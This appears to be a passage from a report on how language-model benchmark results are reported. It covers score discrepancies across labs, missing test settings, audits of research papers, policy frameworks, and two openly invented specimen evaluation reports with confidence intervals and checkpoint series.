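Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, the level at which the database displays a warning. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. If two laboratories each test the same model once on the same 100 questions, and it has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance, and even a two-point gap would suggest a difference in the set-up. A fixed threshold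 therefore produces false alarms on small benchmarks and misses real differences on large ones.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible approach in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can separate the effects of the model from those of the questions. A simple version for pass-or-fail results is

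ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and says that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also estimates how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes. The analysis needs results for individual questions, which the average score on a card doesn't provide.

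### Missing test conditions

The Evaluation Cards database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The sampling temperature is missing for 93.9% and the limit on output length for 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits are always missing.

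These figures probably exaggerate how much developers withhold. The database collects results from leaderboards and evaluation software, so a setting can appear in a technical report and still be missing from the database. *Olmo 3*, for instance, gives the temperature and token limit in its text. Temperature and output length also don't affect log-likelihood scoring.

A comparison of 180 model and benchmark pairs avoids some of these problems. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for each pair. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

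Gringras and Salahshoor looked for similar gaps in academic research. They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. A language model extracted most of the information, and two people checked a sample. Of the papers with full text available, only 18.4% gave the test date. Among the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether that mode was on.

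The missing dates also make their main result uncertain. They estimate that the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For papers without a testing date, the estimate assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

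The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although the papers tested particular models. VERSIO-AI addresses this with items on the exact model version, the kind of system the paper claims to represent, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

### Why training records are absent

VERSIO-AI is for researchers who test other people's models, often through a paid service. They have no access to the training loss or checkpoints, so they would nearly always leave a checklist item about either one blank.

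The other two proposals' omission of training records has more to do with what developers already publish. The EvalCards team wants cards that are easy to write and don't require expensive new tests. Reuel and colleagues left out fields on which developers publish nothing, because earlier documentation schemes failed when they required too much extra work. This makes a standard easier to adopt, but the standard then mostly organises information developers already release.

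Reporting loss and log-likelihood would take developers almost no extra work, at least for base models, so effort is a weak reason for leaving them out, and commercial secrecy is a stronger one.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard describe a related 2019 proposal that researchers plot performance against development effort. The curve shows whether a method won because it was better or because its inventors tuned it for longer. A training record instead plots scores against the amount of training, but both give readers more than the final score.

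### What is voluntary and what is law

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and accepted comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its purpose as encouraging voluntary practices that make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on AI agents' reliability, which a single average score can hide.

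The July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, is narrower. It doesn't cover how to design an evaluation or interpret its results, so deciding whether an improvement in bits per byte is evidence of a new ability falls outside its scope. It also leaves out tests of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's example protocol.

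STREAM, published in a 2025 paper, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that accompany AI models. Reuel and colleagues classify it as a partial reporting framework. It doesn't provide a format for the data from individual test runs.

The EvalCards team notes that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A legal duty to test a model doesn't by itself oblige the provider to publish the scores, let alone the training loss. Reuel and colleagues also reviewed the separate chapters on transparency and on safety and security in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for their framework.

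Journals and conferences can enforce rules on authors without legislation. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of system it claims to represent or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting this would take about two sentences. But the full VERSIO-AI specification gives a different rule, based on the model version and the test date, and they have not reconciled the two. The checklist is still open for comment. Journal and conference rules would not cover a system card that a company publishes on its own website.

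### A specimen report for a base model

None of these templates combines the two practices, so here is an example of a report that does. The models, test and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B answers school science questions more accurately than its predecessor, Model A. Both are base models with 7 billion parameters. |
| Binary metric | Accuracy is 62.0% for B (95% interval 59.9% to 64.1%) and 59.0% for A. B's lead is 3.0 points (1.2 to 4.8). |
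| Continuous metric | The correct answer takes 0.70 bits per byte for B and 0.74 for A. A public file gives the probability of every option. |
| Test size and samples | 2,000 questions with four written-out options and five worked examples in the prompt. Scoring uses log-likelihood, so there is no random sampling. One training run per model. |
| Checkpoint series | Five checkpoints of Model B, in the next table. Accuracy over the last ten saved checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. |
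| Loss record | 0.71 bits per byte on a named public set of English web pages kept out of training, with 4,096 tokens of context and no smoothing. One pass over 4 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant up to 3.5 trillion tokens, then fell to zero. |
| What would count against the claim | B fails to lead on 2,000 new questions of the same kind, or its lead disappears after removing questions found in either model's training data. |

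| Training tokens | Held-out loss (bits per byte) | Correct answer (bits per byte) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 0.80 | 0.89 | 44.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.77 | 0.82 | 50.9% |
| 2 trillion | 0.75 | 0.77 | 55.6% |
| 3 trillion | 0.74 | 0.75 | 57.6% |
| 4 trillion | 0.71 | 0.70 | 62.0% |

The interval for the lead comes from a paired comparison. Model B solved 200 questions that A missed, and A solved 140 that B missed. If the report gave only a separate interval for each model, the intervals would overlap (A's is 56.8% to 61.2%), and a reader might wrongly dismiss the lead as luck.

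Accuracy rose by 2.0 points between 2 and 3 trillion tokens and by 4.4 points over the next trillion. The falling learning rate probably explains the faster rise, so the series doesn't support a forecast for a longer run.

The claim is deliberately narrow. A developer who wanted to say that Model B "understands science better" would need other tests, including some with a different answer format. The report also can't show that B's training recipe is better than A's, because each recipe produced only one model and another random seed might have reversed the ranking.

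The last field lists results that would change the developer's mind. If B's true lead is 3 points, the chance that it fails to lead on a new set of 2,000 questions is less than 1 in 1,000. Such a failure would be strong evidence that the original lead came from luck or from the particular questions used.

### Which fields have evidence behind them

The interval, the test size and the paired comparison follow from ordinary statistics. The 95% level is a convention, and a developer could reasonably use a stricter level for a claim about safety.

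Experiments with small base models support including bits per byte in reports, though the support is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. In the specimen's checkpoint series, accuracy rises each time the correct answer becomes more probable, which is somewhat reassuring. The evidence would be more convincing if the same relationship held across models of several sizes.

Good evidence also supports naming the text used to compute the loss and stating the learning-rate schedule. The choice of English web pages and a context of 4,096 tokens is mostly a convention. Its main advantage is that other developers could adopt it too, making their figures easier to compare.

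Five checkpoints are enough for a readable table, but no experiment has shown that five is the right number. The developer should put the full series in a file, with checkpoints closer together early in training. The standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints is also an approximation, because the model was still improving as the learning rate fell.

The field for contrary evidence is based on general scientific practice. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the space for a link to a *preregistration*, a plan that researchers publish before running a test, is empty for all 635 benchmarks. With so few examples, nobody can yet measure whether these plans make claims about AI models more accurate.

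### A shorter version for a closed reasoning model

This second report is also invented. It describes a model that outsiders can use only through a paid service.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model C solves about three quarters of a set of unpublished competition-style mathematics problems. |
| Binary metric | Pass rate 74.0% (95% interval 69.1% to 78.9%). |
| Finer result | It solved 104 problems in every attempt, 80 in some attempts and 16 in none. |
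| Test size and samples | 200 problems with eight attempts each. |
| Conditions | Exact model identifier and test date, high reasoning effort, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Attempts that reach the limit count as failures. |
| Earlier results | The previous release solved 66.5% of the same problems under the same conditions. |
| Loss record | None. |
| What would count against the claim | A pass rate below 67% on 200 new problems of similar difficulty. |

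The sample size for the interval is 200 problems, because eight attempts at one problem give much less information than single attempts at eight problems. The problems' pass rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, so the standard error is 35 ÷ √200, or about 2.5 points. If the developer treated the 1,600 attempts as independent, the interval would narrow to 71.9–76.1%. The developer might then claim that the model's true pass rate is above 70%, which the correct interval doesn't justify.

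The 67% threshold also allows for chance. Pass rates on two sets of 200 equally hard problems could easily differ by a few points, but a fall of more than seven points would be unusual.

The finer result replaces log-likelihood. It shows that the model is reliable on about half of the problems and inconsistent on 40%, where a user might benefit from trying again. The model might also solve some of the 16 unsolved problems if it had more than eight attempts at each.

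Existing standards cover much more of this version. VERSIO-AI has items for the model identifier, test date, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tool use and number of runs. There is good evidence that several of these can change a score, but the developer should explain the choice of a 64,000-token limit. If many attempts reach that limit, a second result with a higher limit would show how much the pass rate depends on it.

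Leaving out the loss is reasonable here because the claim is about a pass rate after reinforcement learning. The developer could publish the base model's loss in a separate report and include in this one Model C's pass rates after each stage of post-training.
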